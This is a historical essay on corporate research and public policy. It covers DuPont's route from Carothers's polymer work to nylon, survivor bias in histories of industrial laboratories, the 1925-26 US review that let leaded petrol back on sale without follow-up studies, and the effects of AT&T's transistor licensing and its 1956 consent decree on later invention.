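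In the spring of 1930 the group made two discoveries within a month. Bolton had earlier brought DuPont into an acetylene project begun by Julius Nieuwland, a chemist at the University of Notre Dame, and he asked Carothers to look into the chemistry. Arnold Collins, working under Carothers, isolated a new liquid, chloroprene, and found that it had set into a rubbery solid. Less than two weeks later Julian Hill took a polyester with a molecular weight of about 12,000 from the still and pulled it into threads. When he stretched the cold threads further, they became strong and shiny, like silk.

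The rubber went on sale as neoprene. It cost many times more than natural rubber but resisted oil and petrol, so manufacturers bought it for hoses and seals. Neoprene is a weaker example of undirected research than the fibre, because Bolton had been looking for a synthetic rubber since the mid-1920s. No one had asked Carothers for a textile, and he wanted to make long molecules to win a scientific argument.

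Until Hill pulled that fiber, Stine had no benchmark for the work comparable to the price of natural indigo. He could judge it only by whether the chemistry was good and the field was worth understanding.

### From open research to nylon

Stine joined the executive committee in June 1930, and Bolton took over the chemical department. The Depression was reducing sales, and Bolton wanted Carothers's group to make something useful from its results. The first polyesters were unsuitable for clothing because they melted below the boiling point of water and dissolved in cleaning fluids. The group also tried polyamides, which are made with nitrogen compounds instead of the alcohols used in polyesters, but they were hard to work with, and by 1933 Carothers had moved on to other subjects.

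Early in 1934 Bolton pressed Carothers to try again. That May, Donald Coffman drew a good fibre from a polyamide, and the group then made dozens of related compounds to compare. Gerard Berchet made the one that became nylon in February 1935. Carothers preferred a different polyamide, but one of its ingredients came from castor oil and was expensive. Bolton chose Berchet's because DuPont could make both of its ingredients from benzene, which came from coal. With that decision, in the summer of 1935, the project became ordinary development of a set product, though the work was still very difficult.

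DuPont could afford to keep going partly because it had changed how it paid for research. In 1930 the company had tied research budgets to sales, but the heads of its businesses then cut research to improve their own accounts. Walter Carpenter, another of the executives who had built DuPont's financial controls, led a revision in 1934. From then on the company would pay for any well-conceived project that it was prepared to pursue seriously. Hounshell reports that Stine and Carpenter had examined several formulas for the return on basic research and decided that none worked. They had also already seen neoprene, so they had some evidence that such research could succeed.

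Engineers from several departments now worked on nylon. The ammonia department knew how to make the ingredients under high pressure, and the rayon department knew about spinning and textile customers. Managers decided to begin with one use, women's stockings, where silk was expensive and tore easily. This gave the developers a known product to beat, as the indigo chemists had always had.

Carothers killed himself in April 1937, before the public had heard of nylon. Stine announced it in October 1938 to three thousand women's club members in New York. The Pop History Dig says that he told them its threads were as strong as steel, and that they applauded because they thought this meant stockings would never run. The first full-scale plant opened in Seaford, Delaware, at the end of 1939, and stockings went on sale nationwide in May 1940. Within two years DuPont had more than 30 per cent of the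 market for full-fashioned stockings, according to American Heritage. During the war the military took the whole supply for parachutes, ropes and aircraft tyres, though DuPont had not built the plant for those uses.

Concentrating on polyamides also meant that DuPont stopped exploring Carothers's polyesters just before reaching the most valuable one. In 1941 two British chemists, John Rex Whinfield and James Dickson, read Carothers's papers and noticed that he had not tried a polyester made with terephthalic acid, whose stiff ring gives the chain a much higher melting point. Their fibre was excellent, and DuPont had to buy the American rights to sell it as Dacron. Polyester eventually outsold nylon by a wide margin. Bolton's choice was still sensible, since he had one promising fibre and limited staff, and he could not have known how many more combinations Carothers would have had to try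 to find a better one.

### The search for new nylons

After World War II, DuPont's executives wanted more products like nylon. They expected antitrust lawyers to object if the company entered new industries by buying other firms, so they relied on their laboratories for growth and greatly expanded fundamental research.

Hounshell thinks that DuPont misread its own history. Nylon had needed engineers, factories and people who understood the stocking trade, as well as basic science. But radar and the atomic bomb seemed to confirm that basic science produced powerful technology, and DuPont had helped to build the bomb. For about fifteen years, he says, the company spent heavily on research without enough thought for how it would make and sell the results, and the returns diminished. In the 1960s it tried to speed up the process with a New Venture Program, which relaxed some of the usual commercial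 checks.

One of the best-known failures of this period was Corfam, an artificial leather for shoes that DuPont began selling in 1964. It kept its shape so well that it did not stretch to fit the foot, and cheap vinyl and imported leather shoes undercut it. DuPont stopped selling it in 1971 after losing about $100 million. Hounshell says the new ventures ended up "basically bankrupting the company". This is surely too strong, as DuPont remained one of the world's largest chemical firms, but he also reports that it had to borrow money for the first time.

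DuPont's fibre research continued to produce new materials in these years, including Lycra and Kevlar. New fibres needed more marketing than nylon had. *Styling Synthetics*, a study of the company's post-war marketing, describes how DuPont built up its own fashion expertise and courted Paris designers, textile mills and department stores.

Hounshell blames the decline partly on managers who could no longer judge the science. Carpenter and Pierre du Pont had trained as engineers and knew the company's research well. BASF had similar leaders in Carl Glaser and Heinrich Brunck, chemists who joined its board in the 1880s and persisted with indigo through its failures. Later DuPont executives could not tell a good proposal from a bad one, so they turned to financial projections, and Hounshell says people then began to invent the numbers.

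### How much survivor bias flatters the laboratories

Some DuPont executives thought of research as gambling. They could not predict any single result, but over many attempts they expected the successes to pay for the failures. This is reasonable for a company that can make many attempts. If each programme has a 10 per cent chance of producing something like nylon, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent programmes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 90 per cent at 22 programmes. But Stine's programme covered only a handful of fields, and one of them produced most of the results that made it famous.

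By the same arithmetic, a bad investment can look good. Suppose twenty firms each spend $1 million on a laboratory with a 1 in 20 chance of a discovery worth $15 million. On average, they get back 75 cents for each dollar. But at least one firm will probably succeed, earn fifteen times what it spent and have a reason to keep its archives. A reader who knows only that firm will think the others were foolish to close their laboratories.

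The historical record leans towards successful companies and their own accounts. Much of what is in print about BASF's indigo programme, including the figure of 18 million marks, comes from BASF. The standard history of DuPont's research, Hounshell and Smith's *Science and Corporate Strategy*, rests on company records and interviews with employees. According to Hagley's *David A. Hounshell and John K. Smith research notes*, Edward Jefferson, a former research chemist who had become DuPont's chairman, had the idea for the book. When it appeared in 1988, Reynolds wrote in *Where Science, Technology, And Profit Motive Meet* that there had never been a detailed scholarly study of a major American industrial research programme on that scale. The other usual examples, General Electric's laboratory and Bell Laboratories, also belonged to very successful companies.

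Although DuPont sponsored the history, the historians who wrote it also criticised the company's post-war laboratories. Because the history follows one firm over a long period, it includes research programmes that failed. But it leaves out firms that paid for research and then disappeared, and estimating a new laboratory's chance of success would require data on those firms too.

Homburg's notes mention Brooke, Simpson and Spiller, a London dye maker that employed research chemists from the 1870s, at about the time BASF was organising its own. Two of the London chemists, Raphael Meldola and Arthur Green, discovered important dyes there. German firms made more money from some of these dyes than the London company did, and the company had gone out of business before the First World War.

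## Leaded petrol, 1922–1926: permission to sell without public follow-up

In 1923 DuPont began to make tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops petrol engines from knocking. Lead was a well-known poison, but nobody knew whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would harm the public. In January 1926 a committee of medical experts advised the US government that there was no good reason to ban leaded petrol. The committee also asked the government to keep studying the effects as more people used the fuel, but the government did not do so. When another committee took up the question in 1959, Americans were using several hundred times as much tetraethyl lead, and the members could not tell how much more lead people carried in their bodies.

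### Why lead went into petrol

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but above a certain point the mixture burns too fast and the engine knocks. Charles Kettering was president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell a lead additive that reduced knocking. In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he said that cars used only about 5 per cent of the energy in their petrol and that better engines could get at least half as much again.

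Kettering's researchers found that 3 per cent iodine or 2 per cent aniline in the fuel stopped engine knock, but neither was available in large enough quantities. In 1921 they discovered that tetraethyl lead worked at about one part in 1,300, or 3 cubic centimetres per gallon. It left lead oxide on the spark plugs until they added a bromine compound, which carried the lead out through the exhaust.

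Lead had alternatives. Kettering told the conference that alcohol also allowed high compression without knocking, and benzol blends made up 70 per cent of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that the company chose lead over other workable additives, and *Ethyl lead gas history* accuses its executives of falsely claiming that no alternatives existed. But benzol was also poisonous, and it had to fill about 40 per cent of the tank to match a spoonful of tetraethyl lead.

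### Deaths in the factories

Doctors had studied lead poisoning in painters, printers and other workers for more than a century. They knew that lead builds up in the bones and that people can carry it for years without obvious symptoms. France, Belgium and Austria began restricting lead in interior paint in 1909, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants*. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service, the federal health agency, that leaded petrol could be a serious danger. The Service had no money to investigate, so it left the work to the Bureau of Mines, which tested exhaust fumes on animals.

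Concentrated tetraethyl lead is more dangerous than ordinary lead because it passes through the skin and attacks the brain. In October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Four-fifths of those affected there had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Other workers died at a General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey. By May 1925, counts of the dead ranged from 11 to 15, and Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau had tallied 149 poisonings.

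New York City banned leaded petrol altogether, while New York State banned only the sale of the concentrated fluid. A driver who filled up legally in Buffalo could therefore break the law by driving into New York City. On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl company suspended sales.

### The conference of May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, head of the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington for 20 May. He told the delegates that no federal law let him control tetraethyl lead, even if they found it harmful; only states and cities could.

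Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the country's oil last longer. He said its use should stop if it was proved harmful, but not because people feared it. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who had been treating and studying the Dayton workers, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed it was an actual danger to the public. Ohio's health department had written to 13 city health commissioners, and none of the 11 who replied knew of any illness from it. A naval officer said a doctor had found nothing wrong with him after a ten-hour flight with leaded exhaust blowing in his face.

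Critics thought the sellers should have to prove leaded petrol safe. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained tetraethyl lead, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. His colleague David Edsall said that the evidence already showed a hazard and that only long, careful study could show how large it was. He dismissed reports that nobody had fallen ill, because mild lead poisoning looks like many other complaints. Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and an expert on industrial poisons, urged chemists to find a substitute. After 12 deaths, she said, British chemists had replaced a poisonous solvent used on warplanes, even in the middle of a war.

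Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, used carbon monoxide levels in New York's streets to estimate that a person could breathe in half a milligram of lead during ten hours in heavy traffic. This implies at least 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Kehoe, in *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment*, written about 1966, cites a later survey that found averages between 1.4 and 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre in Cincinnati, Philadelphia and Los Angeles. Those are yearly averages for whole cities, not busy streets, but Henderson's figure was probably much too high.

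He predicted the politics more accurately. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he said that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

Two health officials proposed stopping sales until a committee had reported. Howard objected, and the delegates instead praised the company's own decision to suspend sales. They asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. Burnham wanted the study to use only public money. When Cumming asked for objections, one delegate had none, provided that Cumming could get the money.

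### 252 men in Ohio

Cumming did find money for this study. The committee had about six months, which was too short to expose people to leaded petrol and wait for the results, so it looked for people who had already been using it. Some firms in Dayton and Cincinnati had been buying it since 1923 and still had supplies. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes how government doctors examined 252 men in the two cities and at two factories elsewhere in October and November 1925.

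The investigators compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who used ordinary petrol, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol with 21 who did not. The exposed drivers and garage workers had used leaded petrol for about two years. To check whether the tests could detect lead, the investigators also tested 61 men who worked in factories with heavy lead dust.

The doctors' work was careful for 1925. They measured lead in the men's faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign of lead. They also tested wrist and finger strength, which lead can weaken. Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his work history knew which group he was in.

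The two groups of drivers had almost identical results. About 12 per cent of each had definite stippling, compared with more than 90 per cent of the factory workers. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, but the doctors found no clear case of lead poisoning in either group.

The sample was too small to rule out even fairly common harm. Suppose that a fraction *q* of exposed men develop recognisable poisoning within two years. The chance of finding no cases among *n* men is

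(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The two exposed groups had 134 men in total. If leaded petrol poisoned one man in fifty, the doctors would still have had about a 7 per cent chance of finding no cases. They examined no women or children. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 per cent of sales in either city, so the study could not show what would happen to people living where most cars used it.

### Permission, and rules that no state adopted

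The committee signed its report on 17 January 1926. It found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided states regulated it properly. But the committee admitted it had studied few people for a short time. It warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those in Ohio, and that even the slight storage of lead it had found might eventually cause chronic disease. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue it. Two days later a second conference, which Hamilton and Burnham attended, adopted the report unanimously.

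The Public Health Service then drafted rules for the states. One would have required the distributor to choose at least 40 men who mixed the concentrated fluid into petrol, test them regularly and report the results to the Surgeon General. None of the rules provided for testing drivers or city residents.

No state adopted the rules. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), the company president's promise to follow them voluntarily apparently removed the pressure to legislate. The rules included a limit of about 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which came from commercial practice at the time and had no medical basis.

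The same report puts American consumption of tetraethyl lead at about 1 million pounds in 1926, 14.5 million in 1930 and 510 million in 1956. DuPont's production figures from 1925 suggest the earliest entries are too low, perhaps by half, but consumption would still have grown more than two hundredfold in thirty years.

In November 1958 the Ethyl company asked the Surgeon General whether it could raise the limit to 4 cubic centimetres. He still had no legal power over the limit, but he appointed a committee, which met for two days in January 1959. The members said they could not give a conclusive answer because there was too little medical evidence. They found it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations the 1926 committee had asked for, and noted that some authorities thought Americans were already close to the most lead they could tolerate. They accepted the increase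 anyway, but advised introducing it slowly and again asked for research. By September the Ethyl Corporation (1959) had told its customers they could use the higher amount.

### Who paid for the research

Companies that made and sold lead additives paid for most of the research over those decades. Much of it took place at the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, where Kehoe worked. From 1937 his group gave people measured doses of lead to swallow, for up to four years, and from 1950 it had people breathe lead particles. According to Kehoe, the industry alone funded these experiments until 1962, and in about 1966 he had still not published the full results.

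Kehoe defended the arrangement. He wrote that universities, government and industry had very few laboratories for such work in the 1920s, and that a manufacturer ought to pay to find out whether its product was dangerous. Both points are reasonable, but the companies could also decide which studies to pay for. Henderson told the 1925 conference that they had asked him in 1922 to investigate, and had dropped the matter when he said he would do so only if he was free to report whatever he found.

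Some of the research did not depend on the industry. Britain's Ministry of Health held an inquiry in 1928–29, and a Swiss government commission worked from 1947 to 1960. The Public Health Service, state and city officials and the companies together ran the American survey of the early 1960s, which tested more than 2,000 people. But Kehoe conceded that hardly anyone had measured lead in the air before leaded petrol came into general use, so scientists had no satisfactory baseline for the new figures.

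### Patterson, children and the phase-out

At the 1925 conference, Kehoe reported lead in the bodies of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Aub and Edsall thought his tests must be faulty, because their own group seldom found lead in people who had not worked with it. Kehoe went on to treat small amounts of lead as normal and harmless.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged that view in 1965. He had learned to measure traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, and had found contamination almost everywhere. He argued that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. If he was right, comparing one group of Americans with another, as the 1925 study had done, could not reveal a problem they all shared.

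The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives. In 1972 the National Research Council published a review that the agency had commissioned, but several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. The EPA therefore did not base its health assessment on the review, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*.

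In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol by July 1974, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases. To protect health, it also set a timetable for reducing lead in all petrol. The Ethyl company and others sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm, the opposite of the standard Howard had argued for.

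Studies of children then strengthened the case. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the milk teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren who had no symptoms of poisoning. Those with the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least. A national survey also showed that average blood lead had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

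The EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol by about 90 per cent between mid-1985 and January 1986, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### What the 1926 committee could have done

The committee has a good defence of its science. It had a short deadline and found no visible illness in its sample. It used control groups, stated the limits of its evidence and asked for more research. It could not have said on that evidence that leaded petrol had harmed any driver.

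The committee's advice is harder to defend, because it let sales resume before anyone had agreed to pay for the follow-up. No law required the Surgeon General to report again, whereas Britain's alkali inspectors had to report to Parliament every year. The approval had no expiry date, and there was no legal deadline or permanent team of investigators of the kind that later kept some American reviews going.

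The committee could not impose conditions, but its opinion mattered greatly in January 1926 because the company had suspended sales and New York State's health commissioner had said that most health officials would follow the Surgeon General's advice. The committee could have advised that sales resume only after Congress had voted the money, or that a new study begin once sales had grown tenfold. Based on the consumption figures in the 1959 report, sales would have reached that level by 1930. The companies might have refused to follow such advice, but they would have had to refuse publicly.

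A study in 1930 would probably not have detected the harm to children, because Needleman's methods were developed decades later. But it could have started a regular record of lead in people's blood and in city air. The 1959 committee could then have checked whether levels were rising before it accepted a higher limit.

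## Bell's transistor patents, 1952 and 1956: licences for all comers

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Whereas BASF and DuPont used patents to keep rivals out of fields that their own chemists had opened, from 1952 AT&T licensed its transistor patents on standard terms to any firm that paid $25,000 in advance. It also taught the licensees how to make the device. In 1956 it settled an antitrust suit by giving up royalties on every patent it then held.

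Economists have since found that the number of patents citing Bell's rose after each decision, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T was still by far the largest customer and bought from itself.

### An amplifier in search of a use

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current. It can amplify the faint signal from a hearing aid's microphone, or switch a current on and off, which is how a computer carries out logical operations. Vacuum tubes already did both jobs, but they were bulky, ran hot and often burned out.

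Bell Labs began the research in 1946 to understand semiconductors, materials such as germanium that conduct electricity less well than metals. Drawing on laboratory records and talks with the scientists, Nelson (1962) found in *The Link Between Science and Invention* that the project appealed to Bell because it might produce many useful things besides an amplifier. William Shockley, who helped lead the group, designed an amplifier, but its effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated. While investigating why, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain noticed amplification late in 1947 in an experiment they had set up for another purpose. Shockley then worked out a better design on paper, the junction transistor, and Bell had a reliable one by 1951.

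Workers made the early transistors by hand, and slamming a door could change how one performed. "No one quite knew in what uses the transistor would prove economic," Nelson wrote. A list of products that contained vacuum tubes would have been a poor guide to where transistors would be used. Transistors worked poorly at high temperatures, high power and high frequencies, and when Nelson wrote, tubes still outsold them by about two to one in dollars. The transistor mattered most in products that had not been worth making with tubes, such as very compact computers.

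### Why AT&T shared it

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, which made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment and sold it to AT&T's operating companies. The government also accused AT&T of refusing to license patents to competitors. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for the transistor. According to PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999), Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly.

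The engineers had their own reason for licensing the transistor widely. Jack Morton, who ran its development, told a magazine in 1968 that "we couldn't make all the technical contributions" (quoted in PBS's *Sharing the Technology*, 1999). AT&T's network would need huge numbers of amplifiers and switches, so the company would benefit from better transistors whoever improved them.

But Morton was speaking sixteen years after the event, and the internal memos that record the same hope were written about a decade after it. Watzinger and colleagues think AT&T would probably have been less generous without the lawsuit. That seems right, since the engineers' argument applied equally to Bell's other inventions, which AT&T did not license on such easy terms.

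### Twenty-five thousand dollars and nine days

Bell Labs held its first transistor symposium in September 1951 for about 300 people, mostly from the armed forces and their contractors. They learned what transistors could do but not how to make them. In SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, one attendee recalled that the industry later grew far beyond anything the speakers had implied.

A firm had to buy a licence to learn the manufacturing methods. It paid a non-refundable $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5 per cent of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2 per cent from 1953. The advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales at the higher rate, or the first $1.25 million at the lower one. AT&T charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

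More than 100 people from about 40 companies attended the second symposium, which ran for nine days in April 1952 and included a tour of Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell Labs then published the course material, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". The teaching mattered because a patent seldom contains everything a manufacturer needs to know.

EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* reproduces AT&T's list of 35 companies that took licences in 1952, nearly all by the end of April. The licensees included radio and electrical manufacturers, as well as the watchmaker Bulova, National Cash Register, Hughes Tool and the piano maker Baldwin. Each knew its own products and customers far better than Bell Labs did, and for $25,000 it bought the right to use the transistor in whatever applications it later found. Arnold Engineering, which made magnetic parts,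 was among the first to sign, but EEJournal found no evidence that it ever made a transistor.

AT&T did not have to guess which licensee had the right idea, because it would collect a royalty from any that succeeded.

### Texas Instruments and Sony

Texas Instruments, then a small company, took its licence in February 1952. Around the end of that year it hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs to put transistors into mass production. Teal had helped develop the method of growing the large single germanium crystals that good junction transistors required. In May 1954 he spoke about new silicon and germanium devices at a conference on airborne electronics, according to the Computer History Museum's *1954*. Silicon transistors keep working at temperatures that disable germanium ones, which made them attractive for aircraft and missiles. Later that year another company, Regency, used Texas Instruments'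 germanium transistors in the first American pocket radio.

Sony was a young Japanese company struggling to stay in business. The Computer History Museum's *1952* places Sony at the April symposium, but neither of AT&T's lists includes it. Sony applied for a licence in 1953 and received one in 1954. Akio Morita, a co-founder, later recalled that Western Electric's staff had told him hearing aids were the only consumer product he should expect to make. Masaru Ibuka, the other co-founder, wanted to build radios. By 1957 Sony had brought out a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

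Jack Kilby, whose employer Centralab had bought a licence, also trained at the symposium. In 1958, after moving to Texas Instruments, he built one of the first integrated circuits, which combine several electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor.

### Counting the inventions that followed

Historians remember these companies because they succeeded. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger studied the wider effect of the licences in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2021). They started with 110 patents, published by 1952, from Bell researchers who had worked on the transistor. They excluded 27 that wartime secrecy orders had delayed and found suitable controls for 72 of the other 83. Each control was another company's patent from the same year and technology class, with the same number of citations before 1952.

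A patent lists earlier patents that are relevant to it, so citations give a rough measure of follow-on invention. Let *T* be the average number of citations a transistor patent receives from other companies in a year, and *C* the average for the controls. The estimated effect of the licences is

(*T*ₐ − *T*ᵦ) − (*C*ₐ − *C*ᵦ)

where ᵦ marks the years before the licences and ₐ the years after. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general boom in electronics.

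Before 1952 the transistor patents and the control patents were cited at similar rates. From 1953 the transistor patents received extra citations equal to about 136 per cent of the controls' average. This estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a range of roughly 65 to 210 per cent. About 44 per cent of the extra citations came from outside the cited patent's own field, as one would expect if people in many industries were finding uses for the transistor.

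"Transistor patents" is a loose label for this group. Their average filing date was about 1942, five years before the transistor was invented, and one covers an early solar cell. Nagler and colleagues tried three other definitions, which gave between 38 and 199 patents, and got broadly similar results. But in the 2017 paper, which shares three authors with Nagler's, Watzinger and colleagues also counted patents by the researchers' co-inventors and estimated a rise of only 52 per cent. The evidence for a rise is fairly secure, but its estimated size depends heavily on which patents are counted.

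Nagler and colleagues also matched the citing companies to AT&T's lists of symposium guests and first licensees. The groups in the table overlap.

| Companies citing the transistor patents | Extra citations, relative to the controls' average for that group | Share of all extra citations |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies | 136% | 100% |
| Attended a symposium | 612% | 33% |
| Did not attend | 99% | 67% |
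| Among the first licensees | 925% | 20% |
| Neither attended nor among the first licensees | 112% | 60% |

Firms that attended increased their citations much more than others, but they had chosen to come or been chosen by Bell, so many would probably have worked on transistors anyway. Two-thirds of the extra citations came from firms that had sent nobody. Those firms could read the patents and the "Cookbook", and some may have bought licences later, as Sony did. Nagler and colleagues have no full list of later licensees, and they concede that they cannot separate the effect of the licences from that of the teaching. They also cannot tell whether the licences led to inventions that would not otherwise have been made, or only sped up ones that would have been.

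Their hardest problem was finding a fair comparison for an invention as unusual as the transistor. As a check, they compared different groups of companies citing the same Bell patents. IBM, RCA and General Electric already had agreements to share patents with Bell, and their citations rose much less than those from companies outside telecommunications. This suggests that access to the patents explains the difference, since a burst of interest in semiconductors should have affected those three as well. However, IBM fits the group awkwardly, because AT&T listed it as taking a transistor licence in March 1952, and IBM sent people to the symposium.

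### When the royalty fell to zero

The 1956 settlement made the transistor patents free, but citations to them did not rise further. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access and training mattered more than the royalty rate.

The evidence for this is limited. The rate had already fallen to 2 per cent, so the test is little guide to what a royalty of 20 per cent would have done. The early patents were also ageing in a fast-changing field, which could have hidden a small effect, although other methods that allowed for this found no further rise either. The researchers cannot separately measure the effect of the earlier cut, from 5 to 2 per cent, because it came in the same year that they start counting the effect of the licences.

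### The decree of 1956

The Defense Department supported AT&T in the lawsuit. Bell Labs had worked on radar and about a thousand other military projects during the Second World War, and AT&T ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952 the department helped AT&T get the case frozen because of the Korean War. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, later wrote that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

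In mid-1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents at reasonable royalties if it could keep Western Electric. The consent decree of 24 January 1956, a settlement with the force of a court order, went further by requiring AT&T to license all its existing patents without royalties, except to three large firms that already had agreements to exchange patents with it. AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. The decree also barred AT&T from any business except telecommunications, a restriction that became awkward once computers began to use telephone lines.

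The decree freed 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent of those in force in the United States. About 58 per cent of the 7,820 were mainly useful outside the telephone industry.

Watzinger and colleagues studied 4,533 of these patents, all published before the lawsuit began, and compared them with 70,180 controls. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. If the effect was the same for all the freed patents, it came to nearly 1,000 extra citations.

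About 70 per cent of the increase came from young and small firms and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 per cent. These firms and inventors had filed their first patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from everyone else rose by about 6 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero.

The 1956 decree removed the royalty on both groups of patents, but the result was flat for the transistor patents and a 17 per cent rise for the others. The difference may be due to how AT&T had licensed them. After 1952 anyone could buy a transistor licence on published terms. For its other patents AT&T charged between 1 and 6 per cent and bargained over the rate, giving better terms to companies with useful patents to exchange, and a new firm had little to offer. The decree ended this bargaining as well as the royalty, whereas for the transistor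 it only removed a royalty that was already low.

The increase begins in 1955, a year before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues argue that companies could anticipate the decree, since AT&T had made its offer in 1954 and the *New York Times* reported the negotiations in May 1955. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), which summarises the published version of the study, puts the start in 1956.

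### A licence without a customer

The government had brought the case to open up the market for telephone equipment, but Watzinger and colleagues found almost no increase in citations from patents on such equipment. The increase came from patents in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

They attribute this to AT&T's control over the customers. Its operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. A witness made this point to Congress, and in 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

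Another possible explanation, that telephone engineers had run out of ideas, is unlikely. Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell kept filing telephone patents at a healthy rate and that its existing telephone patents were cited in much the same pattern as its others. AT&T kept its hold on the market until a later antitrust case broke up the company in the 1980s.

### What citations miss

A citation shows that two patents are related, but the later inventor may not have needed the earlier one, and sometimes the patent examiner added the citation. Counting patents also misses the many useful inventions that were never patented, and it gives a trivial patent the same weight as the integrated circuit. Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but only by assuming that none of them would have existed without the freed patents.

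Licensing might also make firms more willing to cite. A company that uses a rival's patent without permission has a reason not to mention it, and a licence removes that reason. Part of the measured rise in citations could therefore reflect greater candour.

Both teams partly guarded against this by also counting all new patents in the narrow fields that the licences or the decree affected, whether or not those patents cited Bell. Those totals rose too. After the decree, fields that contained a freed Bell patent had about 25 per cent more patent applications than expected, excluding Bell's own. But that rise began in 1953, before the decree, so the decree cannot have caused all of it. The transistor licences probably account for some of the early growth, although that growth does not disappear when the computer patents are left out.

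### Military buyers

The armed forces were important customers from the start. They would pay high prices for small, light equipment, which gave manufacturers an income while transistors were still too expensive for most other buyers. By about 1960 the military bought nearly half of American semiconductor output by value. Nelson reported that almost all new American systems for airborne navigation, bombing and fire control used transistors.

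This makes it harder to judge how much credit the licences deserve. A new firm needed customers as well as permission to make transistors, and in the telephone industry permission was of little use without customers. Military demand cannot easily explain the whole increase in citations, because RCA and General Electric were large defence contractors and their citations rose far less. But it may explain why an open licence was so productive in this decade. Sony succeeded without military demand, but by then American firms had spent several years improving transistors, partly with military money.

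### Why AT&T could afford to be generous

AT&T lost little by giving up its patents. Bell Labs kept growing, from about 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and shifted more of its research towards telephones. It built on its own earlier patents slightly less often, but other companies' additional work more than offset the decline.

Few companies could have licensed such an invention to all comers at so little cost. Regulators set AT&T's telephone charges to give it a steady return on its investment, so it did not depend on selling transistors or collecting royalties. Any improvements licensees made to the transistor would also be used in AT&T's own network. A firm like DuPont had to recover the cost of its laboratories from sales, and would have had much more to lose by licensing nylon to every rival in 1940.

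## Whirlwind and IBM's System/360, 1944–1970: computers built for uses not yet known

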